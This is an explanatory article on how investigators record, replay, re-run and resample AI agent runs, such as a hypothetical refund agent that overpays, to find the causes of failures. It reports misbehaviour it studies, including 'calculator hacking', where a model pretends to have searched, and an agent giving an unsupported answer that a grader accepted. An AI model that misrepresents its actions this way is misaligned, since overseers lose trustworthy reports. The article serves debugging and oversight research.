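A replay recomputes only what is inside the boundary. If a small language model ran on a CPU under rr, the replay should repeat the model's calculation, including every token's score. But rr turns off programs' direct access to GPUs, where most models run, and a hosted model runs on another company's machines. For most agents, the model is therefore outside the boundary, and the recorder can save only what the model returned.

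### Workflows that survive a crash

Companies already use this kind of replay to keep agents running. The software company Temporal makes a system for durable workflows, which can continue after the machine running them crashes. Developers write workflow code that decides what to do next, and this code must make the same requests in the same order whenever it receives the same inputs. They put anything unpredictable, including calls to a language model, into separate functions called activities.

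Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* explains the recovery. The system logs each request and its result. After a crash, it runs the workflow code again from the beginning with the original input. When the code requests an activity that had already finished, the system returns the stored result instead of running the activity again. Once the log runs out, the workflow continues live. If the shop's server crashed after round 2, the refund agent could get the order and the policy from the log and call the model only for round 3.

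In a blog post, Temporal (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that crashes after booking flights to Whistler, Canada. If the agent started again from scratch, it might book flights to Japan. With the log, it keeps the Whistler flights and looks for a hotel there. This kind of recovery requires the model's earlier choices, but not the reasons for them. Temporal says OpenAI's Codex web agent runs on its system.

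### Matching each call to the record

Playback for agents follows a short procedure:

1. The harness starts a model call or a tool call, and the replay software intercepts it.
2. The software looks for the matching entry in the record.
3. If it finds one, it returns the saved output and the harness continues.
4. If it finds none, it stops, because the harness has done something it did not do in the original run.

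The refund run has seven entries. Chronicle, the system from Chawla and Koul, would label them by name and count, roughly as follows:

| Entry | Saved output |
|---|---|
| model[1] | A call to look up the order |
| lookup_order[1] | Ten chairs at 90 dollars, total 900 dollars |
| model[2] | A call to open the refund-policy page |
| open_page[1] | The text of the policy |
| model[3] | A call to refund 900 dollars |
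| refund[1] | The payment service's confirmation |
| model[4] | The message to the customer |

During playback, the third model call receives the third saved model output. The harness parses it and calls the refund tool, but the replay software returns the saved confirmation, so no money moves.

Systems differ most in how they find the matching entry. Temporal compares an activity's type and identifier with the entry at the same position in the log, but ignores its arguments. Chronicle returns the third saved output to the third call of the same name, and raises an error if the number of calls differs from the record. A stricter system could also compare the full input of every call. These methods detect different changes to the harness:

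| Change to the harness | Temporal | Chronicle | Full inputs, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens the policy page an extra time | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| It runs two different tools in the opposite order | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| It adds an instruction to the model's input | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Strict matching also stops a playback over harmless changes. If the harness writes the current date into the model's input, a playback on any later day will fail at the first model call. Developers can exclude the date from the comparison, but they have to judge in advance which differences are harmless.

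Loose matching can mislead an investigator. Suppose an engineer adds the instruction "refund only the damaged item" and plays back the run. Chronicle would return the recorded call for 900 dollars. The engineer might conclude that the instruction doesn't work, although it was never sent to the model.

### Six recorded incidents

Chawla and Koul published a test of Chronicle in September 2026, using six short incidents in which an agent did something harmful. In one, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul played back all six incidents 20 times, and every playback matched its record without calling a model. One pass through all six took 3.5 milliseconds.

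Chawla and Koul simulated the model calls in these incidents with a program that always gave the same output. This made little difference to the playback, which would not have called a real model anyway, but it made the recording easier. Real models may send a response in pieces, request several tools at once or fail partway through. Chronicle keeps only the assembled version of a response that arrives in pieces, does not capture tool calls that run in parallel, and cannot yet reproduce a recorded error. Each incident also had only three steps, with no loops or retries. The 20 identical playbacks are therefore good evidence that Chronicle can match short, simple recordings, but weak evidence that it could capture a long run of a real agent.

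Recording adds little delay. Chronicle added about 23 microseconds per call. In a separate test with a real model on a laptop, calls took about three seconds with or without recording, and the difference was within normal variation.

### Running chosen steps live

Many companies already store records of their agents' runs, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that developers who inspect these records rarely turn what they find into automated tests. Chronicle mixes live and recorded steps, a method Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. This is meant to make such tests easier to create, because the live steps can run new code.

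For the chair order, the shop could add a check to the refund tool that rejects any refund above the price of the damaged item. To test it, a developer would take the first three model outputs, the order and the policy from the record, then run the new refund tool on a test account. The tool would receive the recorded request for 900 dollars and should reject it. The shop could repeat this test whenever it changed its software, without paying for the three model calls again.

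Full playback can't test the check, because it returns the saved confirmation whatever code the refund tool contains. Chawla and Koul showed this by running full playback and cut-point replay on three versions of each tool: the original, one corrected with a safeguard, and the corrected one with a harmless edit added. In every incident, full playback failed all three versions, while cut-point replay failed only the original. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, safeguards and tests together, so the perfect score confirms that cut-point replay works as designed but doesn't show how many faults it would find in other software.

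They also made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and counted how many changed a test's verdict. Cut-point replay caught 51, while full playback caught none because it never ran the altered tools.

Cut-point replay missed 141 alterations, but none of them let the recorded harmful action through. Of these, 31 affected only details that the test deliberately ignored, such as a status label. The other 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. Each recording contains only one input, which is a weakness. If someone raised the shop's limit from 90 to 500 dollars, the tool would still reject a 900-dollar refund and the test would still pass, but the agent could now refund 500 dollars for one chair.

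Once the tool refuses the payment, the rest of the record no longer fits, because the recorded message in round 4 confirms a refund that the new tool has blocked. Chawla and Koul also ran the last model call live, though again with a simulated model. A real model might pass the case to a human or try ten refunds of 90 dollars, each within the limit. Cut-point replay can show that a safeguard would have stopped the recorded payment, but the shop would need to run the real model to find out what the agent might do next.

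### What a successful playback establishes

Playback is most useful for finding faults in the harness. An engineer can repeat a run as often as necessary, pausing at any step, or play one recording through two versions of the harness. If the same recorded model output leads to a refund of 90 dollars in the old version and 900 dollars in the new one, the change to the harness caused the error.

A playback that reaches the end also shows that the record contains enough to drive the harness, provided the playback used no outside input. Developers need to check for such input because any call they forgot to mark in Chronicle runs live. Disconnecting the computer from the network would reveal an unmarked web request, but not an unmarked clock reading, which could still make the playback differ from the original run.

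Playback can recover model inputs that nobody saved. The harness builds each input from earlier outputs and tool responses, so playing those back through the same version of the harness with the same settings recreates the inputs. Playback cannot recover anything the model provider added on its own servers.

A record that is complete enough for playback may lack the model's version and sampling settings, which are needed to run the model again but not to play back the recording. Playback also can't show how likely the model was to choose a refund of 900 dollars. Twenty playbacks would all produce that amount, even if the model had only a 10 percent chance of choosing it in the original run.

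### Reasoning missing from the record

Before calling the refund tool, the model may have written that each chair cost 900 dollars. That sentence would not prove why the model overpaid, but it would suggest that the model more likely misread the order than misapplied the policy. Customers of the largest AI companies usually cannot save such text because the companies do not return it.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. The summary is off by default on Claude 5 and later models, so a harness using the default settings saves an empty field. Several recent Claude models may also refuse if asked to repeat their reasoning in an answer.

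OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, documents a separate field that contains the chain of thought as ordinary text.

| Company | Readable reasoning by default | Most that a customer can request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 5 and later) | None | A summary |
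| OpenAI | None | A summary, on models that support it |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | None | A summary, which may be empty |
| DeepSeek (V4) | The full chain of thought | The full chain of thought |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let the model continue its reasoning in later rounds without showing that reasoning to the customer. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy, which the harness sends back with the next request. OpenAI and Google can either do the same or keep the reasoning on their own servers. If they keep it, the shop's record may contain only a reference to the stored conversation.

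A playback can succeed even when the model's reasoning is encrypted and unreadable to the shop, because the harness just passes the encrypted text along. The shop should still save the encrypted copy, since Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and a later run of the model may need it.

But the companies restrict how customers can reuse these copies. On Anthropic's newest models, a request may fail if an investigator edits an earlier message and then sends the reasoning that followed it. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes the reasoning in this case and can report the removal in its response. An investigator who missed that report might think only the policy page had changed, when the model had also lost its earlier reasoning.

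An outside expert may be unable to use the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic accepts Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one, and OpenAI removes reasoning that came from another organisation. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can currently use Fable 5.2's reasoning, so the shop's copies might also become useless if Anthropic retired both models.

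DeepSeek's customers don't have this problem. In an example from DeepSeek's documentation, a weather agent writes that it needs tomorrow's date before it can look up the forecast and then calls the date tool. When the agent uses tools, the harness has to send this text back in later requests, so it already has a readable copy to store. If the shop had used DeepSeek's service, or run an open-weight model itself, it could have saved everything the model wrote before it chose 900 dollars.

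## Running the model again on recorded tool responses

An investigator has to run the model live to learn whether it would choose 900 dollars again. The agent may never face the same choice in a fresh run, so the investigator can instead restore the recorded run up to a chosen step and let the model continue from there.

### Restoring the run up to a chosen step

The procedure works as follows:

1. The harness restarts with the original task and settings, and the replay software plays back the run up to the chosen step.
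2. At the chosen step, the model receives the recorded input and generates a new output.
3. If the model makes the same tool call as in the original run, the software returns the recorded response.
4. If the model makes a different call, the re-run has reached its divergence point, the first step at which it differs from the record. The response then has to come from somewhere else.

For the chair order, the investigator would restore rounds 1 and 2, which give the model the order and the policy page, and then run round 3 live. The software can record the amount in the new refund call and stop the call before it reaches the payment service. Restarting in round 2 is harder because the agent may open a page that the original run never opened.

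Coding agents also change files, so restarting one from a chosen step requires restoring its files as well as its messages. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) saves versions of the files during the run and loads the version from that step. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, repeated the recorded commands in a fresh container. Of 11,702 commands, 99.99 percent gave the same return code, which indicates success or failure. Two commands can give the same code and still leave different files, so *ControlScope* (2026) describes a stricter check that also compares what the agent observed and the files at the end.

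Neither method restores services outside the container. Luan and colleagues point out that a stored success message does not recreate what the original call created. If the investigator restored the refund run up to round 4, the model would read that the payment had gone through, but a test account would show no payment. An agent that checked the account would find a contradiction that never arose in the original run.

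### How soon a re-run leaves the record

Gonuguntla measured how much of a record stays usable after a restart. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, repaired software at temperature zero. Gonuguntla restored each run to a point 30 or 70 percent of the way through, then continued it once with the same model and once with the other. The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded actions that the agent repeated before it first issued a different command.

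| Original model | Model after the restart | Restart at 30% | Restart at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 74% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 27% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 8% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 3% | 34% |

The two bottom rows are relevant when the original model has been retired. After an early restart, about three-quarters of the runs with a substitute model differed from the record at the first command. The recorded tool responses are then of little use, because they are the results of commands that the new model did not issue.

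The comparison required commands to match character for character, so some of these differences were probably harmless. The two models' weights were also compressed differently, so model size alone may not explain why one repeated itself more than the other.

### When the agent makes an unrecorded call

Suppose the investigator restarts the refund run in round 2 and the model opens the returns page, which is not in the record. The replay software has four options.

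| Option | What happens in the refund case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The re-run ends without a refund decision | The re-runs that finish are the ones most like the original |
| Return the nearest recorded response | The agent receives the refund-policy page instead | The agent acts on a page it did not request |
| Call a sandbox (an isolated copy of the tool) | The agent opens the returns page on a copy of the website | The copy may come from another date |
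| Have a model simulate the tool | A second model writes a plausible returns page | The invented rule may differ from the real one |

Stopping a re-run when it leaves the record avoids false information, but it can bias the results. Suppose 20 percent of re-runs leave the record by opening the returns page, and all of them would go on to refund 900 dollars, compared with 10 percent of the others. The true rate of overpayment is 28 percent, but an investigator who discards every re-run that leaves the record would report 10 percent.

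Returning the response to the most similar recorded request is safe only if the two requests mean the same thing. *Firefly* (2026) describes an agent-training system that first looks for an exact match. If there is none, a language model compares the request with similar recorded ones. The agent gets a recorded response if the difference is trivial, such as a plural in a search term, and an error otherwise. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9 percent were exact copies of real ones. Errors can also mislead the agent. If it gets one for the returns page, it may conclude that the shop has no such page.

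Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for any live tool that could do damage. A sandbox is the most reliable option for a shop that can copy its own website and database as they stood before the run. Simulation may be the only way to continue when a service belongs to another company.

Simulators often get details wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares two simulators with 50 real interactions on the workplace app Lark, half of which had failed, starting each simulation from the state the app was in. One simulator returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes, which an agent might need to decide what to try next. The other, built from program code, reproduced the real responses much more closely.

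In *Gecko* (2026), one language model writes the tool responses and another judges whether the agent completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7 percent of successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3 percent when it used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5 percent of failures in both cases. Simulated tools therefore gave usable but somewhat weaker evidence about success than real ones.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

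OpenAI re-runs past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last response and have the new model write a replacement. They then count how often the new responses contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

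Agents make this harder, since one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. An unreleased model with live tools could also cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools for about 120,000 runs of coding agents by OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original run, including its tool responses
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
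- a database of tool calls and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services

In a test of the result, GPT-5.4 saw the beginning of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one with simulated tools. It had to identify the real one, which guessing would get right 50 percent of the time. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent when it had all four.

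This is strong evidence that simulated tools can look real, at least to GPT-5.4, but weaker evidence that their contents are correct. A simulated returns page that offers "the full price of the order" looks as realistic as one that offers "the price of the returned items", but the two could lead to different refunds. In a second check, GPT-5.4 re-ran its own coding work with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of those in the real runs, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

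The method did worse on one behaviour in ChatGPT, "calculator hacking", which OpenAI tested separately and without these simulated tools. A model doing this uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI reports that the median error across the predictions was much smaller, a factor of 1.5.

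The prediction could have failed because people used GPT-5.4 differently from the older model, or because the re-run environment differed from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the conversations now matched the deployment, any remaining error came from the environment. The environment was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including this one. Without the error it introduced, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its re-runs generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed this.

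OpenAI had the weights, the servers and the original conversations, and still underestimated one behaviour 21-fold. An outside investigator has much less control but can run the same kind of check. The shop could take 1,000 ordinary refund decisions from its records, re-run each once, and compare the share of overpayments with the share in the records. If 40 of the recorded decisions were overpayments but only two of the re-runs are, the model or the re-run environment has changed, and a low overpayment rate in re-runs of the chair order would be weak evidence about the original decision.

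### How often 536 failures recurred

Luan and colleagues tested whether restoring the history makes a failure more likely to recur. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed run where an error led to the failure.

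They then repeated each failed run three times from the beginning and three times with SymTrace, their replay tool. SymTrace restored everything before the marked step and ran the rest live. A language model judged whether the same failure recurred.

| | Full re-run | Restored history |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

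SymTrace restored the recorded history exactly in all 1,608 attempts, so faulty restoration does not explain why about a fifth of them failed to reproduce the error. In one task, three attempts with identical histories gave three different unsupported answers without any further tool calls. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeat because there had been too many requests. The judge also missed some failures that did recur, which accounted for all five clear errors found in a manual check of 72 verdicts.

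Most restored histories were also short. In 71 percent of cases, SymTrace reused only two or three recorded events, which raised the recurrence rate by about 10 percentage points. When it reused nine or more, the rate rose by about 26 points. Restoring the history therefore helps most with long runs, where a fresh start has the most chances to diverge from the original.

Running the model at temperature zero may have made the failures recur more often than they would at ordinary settings. Luan and colleagues also tested only one model, and because they requested it by an alias, they could not confirm which version they had tested.

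### Why a successful retry does not prove a repair

The same study compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. Some methods restarted the task and made up to three attempts. Others restored the history up to one step, added an instruction there, and made a single attempt.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restore to a suspicious step and describe the problem | 1 | 20.15% |
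| Start again with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again and reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Restore to a random step and ask the agent to re-check it | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restore to the last step and ask the agent to re-check it | 1 | 1.31% |

The best method used fixed rules and a language model to find a step that showed signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating a failed action, and then told the agent what seemed to be wrong. The random-step row shows roughly how many failures a restart with a vague instruction would fix anyway, so most of the 20.15 percent probably came from choosing a better step, giving a more specific instruction, or both. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

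"Repaired" here means only that the benchmark's grader accepted the new result. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never obtained the weather data. On a plain restart, the agent answered 30 percent and admitted that it was relying on general historical patterns. The grader accepted this answer, so the run counted as repaired even though the original fault, the missing data, remained.

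An agent that succeeds at a task can also fail on a retry. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed. Of the 162 repetitions, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. If an engineer changes an instruction and the next run succeeds, the unchanged agent might have succeeded too.

### Estimating how typical an action was

Many re-executions from the same point can show how often the model makes a given choice. Researchers call this resampling. Suppose the investigator restores the refund run to the start of round 3 and has the model continue 50 times. If it refunds 900 dollars in 30 of them, the estimated rate is 60 percent. An approximate 95 percent interval is

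0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.6 ± 0.136

or 46 to 74 percent. An exact calculation gives about 45 to 74 percent. To narrow the margin to five percentage points either way, the investigator would need about 370 re-executions.

A rate of 60 percent would show that the model is prone to overpaying on this input, and the shop should expect more overpayments in similar cases. The rate would not show what caused the overpayment.

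If none of the 50 re-executions refunds 900 dollars, the true overpayment rate could still be several percent. An agent that overpays at a rate of p has a (1 − p)⁵⁰ chance of never overpaying in 50 attempts, and that chance falls to 5 percent only when p reaches 5.8 percent. As a rule of thumb, seeing no events in n attempts is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same reasoning to much rarer behaviour. With 100,000 responses, they had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of any behaviour with a true rate of 0.003 percent.

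If the record shows that an agent overpaid a refund, and 50 re-runs all pay the correct amount, the record may still be true. Investigators usually examine a run because something unusual happened in it. An agent that overpays in 1 percent of cases makes about 100 wrong payments in 10,000 refunds. If an investigator re-ran one of those 100 cases 50 times, and the agent overpaid at the same 1 percent rate, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no overpayment.

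The result also depends on where the model restarts. Suppose the model overpays in 10 percent of re-executions from the start of round 3, but in 95 percent of those from just after it wrote "each chair costs 900 dollars". Overpaying was then nearly certain once the model had written that sentence, but the model was unlikely to write it. This comparison is possible only if the reasoning is readable and the service lets the model continue from it.

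### Scoring the recorded tokens

Anyone with the model's weights can often get a probability without generating new output. The investigator runs the model once on the recorded input and output as one text and looks up the probability it gives to each recorded token. If "900" had a probability of 10 percent, this single pass shows that figure, apart from small rounding differences. Estimating the same probability from fifty re-executions, five of them with overpayments, would give a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 22 percent.

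Scoring is also cheap. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put reading at three to five times the speed of writing.

Scoring gives the probability of the recorded text, while resampling estimates how often the model takes the same action, whatever the wording. If many different lines of reasoning could end in a 900-dollar refund, the overpayment may be common even though each text is extremely unlikely. A tiny total probability is normal for any long output: 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a total of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The probabilities of individual tokens are more informative. An investigator could look for the first improbable token in the reasoning that pointed towards 900, then resample from just before it.

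The record has to contain the exact tokens. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) warns that converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. For example, the model might have written "900" as "9" and "00", while the software that reads the saved text treats it as one token. The investigator would then be scoring a token that the model never chose. The system in *Occamy-1.0* avoids this by saving the ID numbers of the tokens that pass between the harness and the model.

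### Checking which model produced an output

Scoring can also test whether a record fits the model that supposedly wrote it. The check is simple if the original server added its numbers in a repeatable way. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every score and token matched across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU. On a different type of GPU, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to fail an exact comparison.

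Most servers do not repeat their arithmetic exactly, so Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates small differences. It uses the Gumbel form of sampling, in which the decoder picks the token with the highest total of score (zᵢ) and random amount (gᵢ):

sᵢ = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

A checker with the same weights, input and seed can calculate these totals again. The test measures how far the recorded token falls short of the best one:

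δ = (highest total) − (total of the recorded token)

In the earlier example, "90" scored 5.2 and "900" scored 3.0 at a temperature of 1. If the seed gives them random amounts of 0.2 and 2.9, the totals are 5.4 and 5.9, so the decoder should have picked "900". δ is then 0 if the record contains "900" and 0.5 if it contains "90". A gap of 0.5 is more than rounding would normally explain, and could come from a wrong seed, a different model, a server fault or an edited record.

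Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between the original server and the checker. One mismatch is weak evidence, so the test averages δ over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting compression of only the stored intermediate results was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With such small changes, the altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time. A refund call of a few dozen tokens is therefore too short for a reliable test, but a long run that includes the model's reasoning might be enough.

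If nobody saved the seed, the checker can use the average improbability of the recorded tokens instead. This test can require five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until the average looks right. At temperature zero the checker needs no seed, because each recorded token should have the highest score.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method in which the server saves a short numerical fingerprint of the model's internal state as it generates text. The method detected 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, so somebody could write the refund call by hand, run it through the right model, and obtain a valid fingerprint.

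A good match in any of these tests means the record is consistent with the stated model and settings, but a very similar model could have chosen the same tokens. A clear mismatch over a long text is more decisive, although it does not show what caused it.

All these checks need the model's weights, so customers can apply them to open-weight models but not to closed ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders can test a closed service by collecting many responses and looking for statistical signs of another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how to estimate the share of requests that a substitute model answers, but cites evidence that developers can train a weaker model to pass such tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response can reveal that a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model.

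Such a test might show that a service diverts 10 percent of its traffic, but not whether it diverted the refund request. To find out, the shop would have to ask the provider to check its own logs or score the recorded call, and the shop could not independently verify the answer.

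## Changing one thing and running the agent again

To find out what leads the model to overpay in 60 percent of re-runs, an investigator can change one part of its input, run it again many times and see whether it overpays more or less often.

### Comparing two sets of re-runs

Suppose the investigator suspects the refund policy, which allows customers to claim back "the price of damaged goods". The experiment has four steps:

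1. Restore the run to the start of round 3, when the model has read the order and the policy but has not yet chosen an amount.
2. Have the model continue 50 times from the original input, and count the overpayments.
3. Change the policy to "the price of the damaged item only", leave everything else as it was, and have the model continue another 50 times.
4. Compare the two rates.

If the model overpays in 30 of 50 re-runs with the original policy and 12 of 50 with the clearer one, the rate falls from 60 to 24 percent, a drop of 36 points. An approximate 95 percent interval for the drop is

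0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) = 0.36 ± 0.18

or 18 to 54 points. The interval is well clear of zero, so the wording of the policy very probably affects how often the model overpays. Something else must matter too, because the model still overpays about a quarter of the time.

The 50 re-runs with the original policy are needed because the unchanged agent pays the right amount 40 percent of the time, and so has a 78 percent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the steps responsible for a failure, a language model proposes several replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. If the agent's later steps vary at random, each extra replacement gives the run another chance to succeed by luck, which would make a step that had no effect count as responsible.

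The investigator should also check the restored state against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a faulty restoration can go unnoticed. They saved a simulated tool environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each, with a fixed script in place of the model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of 24 cases when the simulated tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that too, all 24 cases matched the uninterrupted run.

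Comparing edited with unedited re-runs would not have exposed this fault, because both would have started from the same incomplete state. Checking the final results would not have exposed it either, because they never differed.

### Edits that change more than intended

The new policy says "item" instead of "goods", adds the word "only" and is slightly longer than the old one. The investigator wants to test whether a clearer rule prevents the error, but "only" might make the model more cautious about any payment. A second edit can help separate these explanations. If "the usual price of damaged goods" leaves the error rate near 60 percent, changing the wording alone is probably not enough. If "the price of each damaged item" lowers the rate as much as the first edit did, "only" was probably not responsible.

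Where text appears can matter as much as what it contains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved the same wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. An investigator who tests the policy by pasting the clearer rule into the customer's message would therefore change both the rule and its apparent source.

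An investigator who edits an early step has to choose between keeping the recorded later steps and running them live. Suppose the investigator changes the order record, which the model read in round 1. If the recorded round 2 stays in place, the experiment measures how the order record affects the amount when the agent has opened the same policy page. If round 2 runs live, the result also includes any effect on which page the agent opens. Both measurements are valid, but they can give different numbers.

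The results of rerunning the whole task from the start are even harder to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Its system, which adjusts what an agent keeps in its input, instead edits the input to a single decision.

Finally, the edit has to match the rest of the agent's environment. An investigator who changes the order total in the model's input should also change it in the copy of the order database, in case the agent looks up the order again.

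### Causes that act together

Testing one edit at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose the number 900 appears both in the order record, as the total, and in the customer's message, which mentions "my 900-dollar order". The investigator removes each mention separately, and then both:

| | Message mentions 900 | Message does not |
|---|---|---|
| Order record shows the total | 60% overpaid | 58% overpaid |
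| Order record does not | 57% overpaid | 15% overpaid |

In these invented results, each edit alone has almost no effect, because the model can still read the number in the other place. Only the fourth combination shows that the number matters.

The opposite happens when a failure needs two things to go wrong. Shah built a small artificial example to test *Causal Agent Replay*, in which the investigator resamples a step from the same model instead of editing it. In the example, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when resampled. With both steps as recorded, failure is certain. Resampling one step lowers the failure rate to 30 percent, and resampling both lowers it to 9 percent. Each step alone therefore seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total, but the two together account for only 91.

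Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be put back as recorded. Restoring a step first raises the failure rate from 9 to 30 percent, and restoring it second raises the rate from 30 to 100 percent:

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. This result confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known in advance, but Shah did not test it against known causes in real agents.

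Drawing a step again means drawing every later step again too. If the investigator restarts the refund run at round 1, the agent will often refund the right amount because it also gets a new chance at round 3. Looking up the order in round 1 would then seem to have caused the overpayment. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which a new draw still clearly changes the outcome. In the refund run that is round 3, since rewriting the confirmation in round 4 cannot bring the money back.

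### Effects that too few re-runs would miss

With five re-runs of each version, the investigator might see three overpayments with the original policy and one with the clearer policy. This 40-point drop is larger than before, but its rough interval runs from a 95-point drop to a 15-point rise. If the true rates are 60 and 24 percent, the difference would be statistically significant only about 36 percent of the time with ten re-runs of each version, and more than 95 percent of the time with 50 of each.

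Smaller effects take far more re-runs to detect. If an edit lowered the rate from 60 to 50 percent, an investigator using 50 re-runs per version would fail to detect the change more than four times out of five. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 390 re-runs per version. A result of "no significant difference" after 50 re-runs per version is therefore weak evidence that an edit has no effect.

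Trying many edits raises the risk of a false positive. If an investigator tests 15 edits that have no effect, each at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 54 percent chance that at least one will seem to work. The investigator should therefore test a promising edit on a fresh set of re-runs before relying on it.

Testing every event in a record also takes many re-runs. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) gives the total as the number of events times the edits per event times the repetitions per edit. Trying three edits to each of the seven entries in the refund record, 50 times each, would take 1,050 re-runs. Cha and colleagues trained a program to predict, without any re-runs, which events in a record are worth testing. On kinds of record it had not seen in training, its top five picks included 93 percent of the events it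 was meant to find. Such predictions can help an investigator decide which events to test first, but the investigator still has to re-run the agent to test them.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the whole procedure. Their system, CHIVE, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic in August 2026. It looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers and then tests possible causes by editing the prompt. It has four steps:

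1. Sample: the model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Screen: a second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes one yes-or-no question, which stays the same throughout, for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. Investigate: an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects another batch of answers and measures how the rate has changed.
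4. Verify: a separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code alone, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

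In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc", so it had been copying the name from there.

An investigation cost about two dollars or less, not counting running the model under study. The method seems affordable for investigating an important failure, at least when the input is short. Most of CHIVE's prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and only about 9 percent involved tools or standing instructions. Applying the method to a long agent run would also require restoring the files and tools at each restart.

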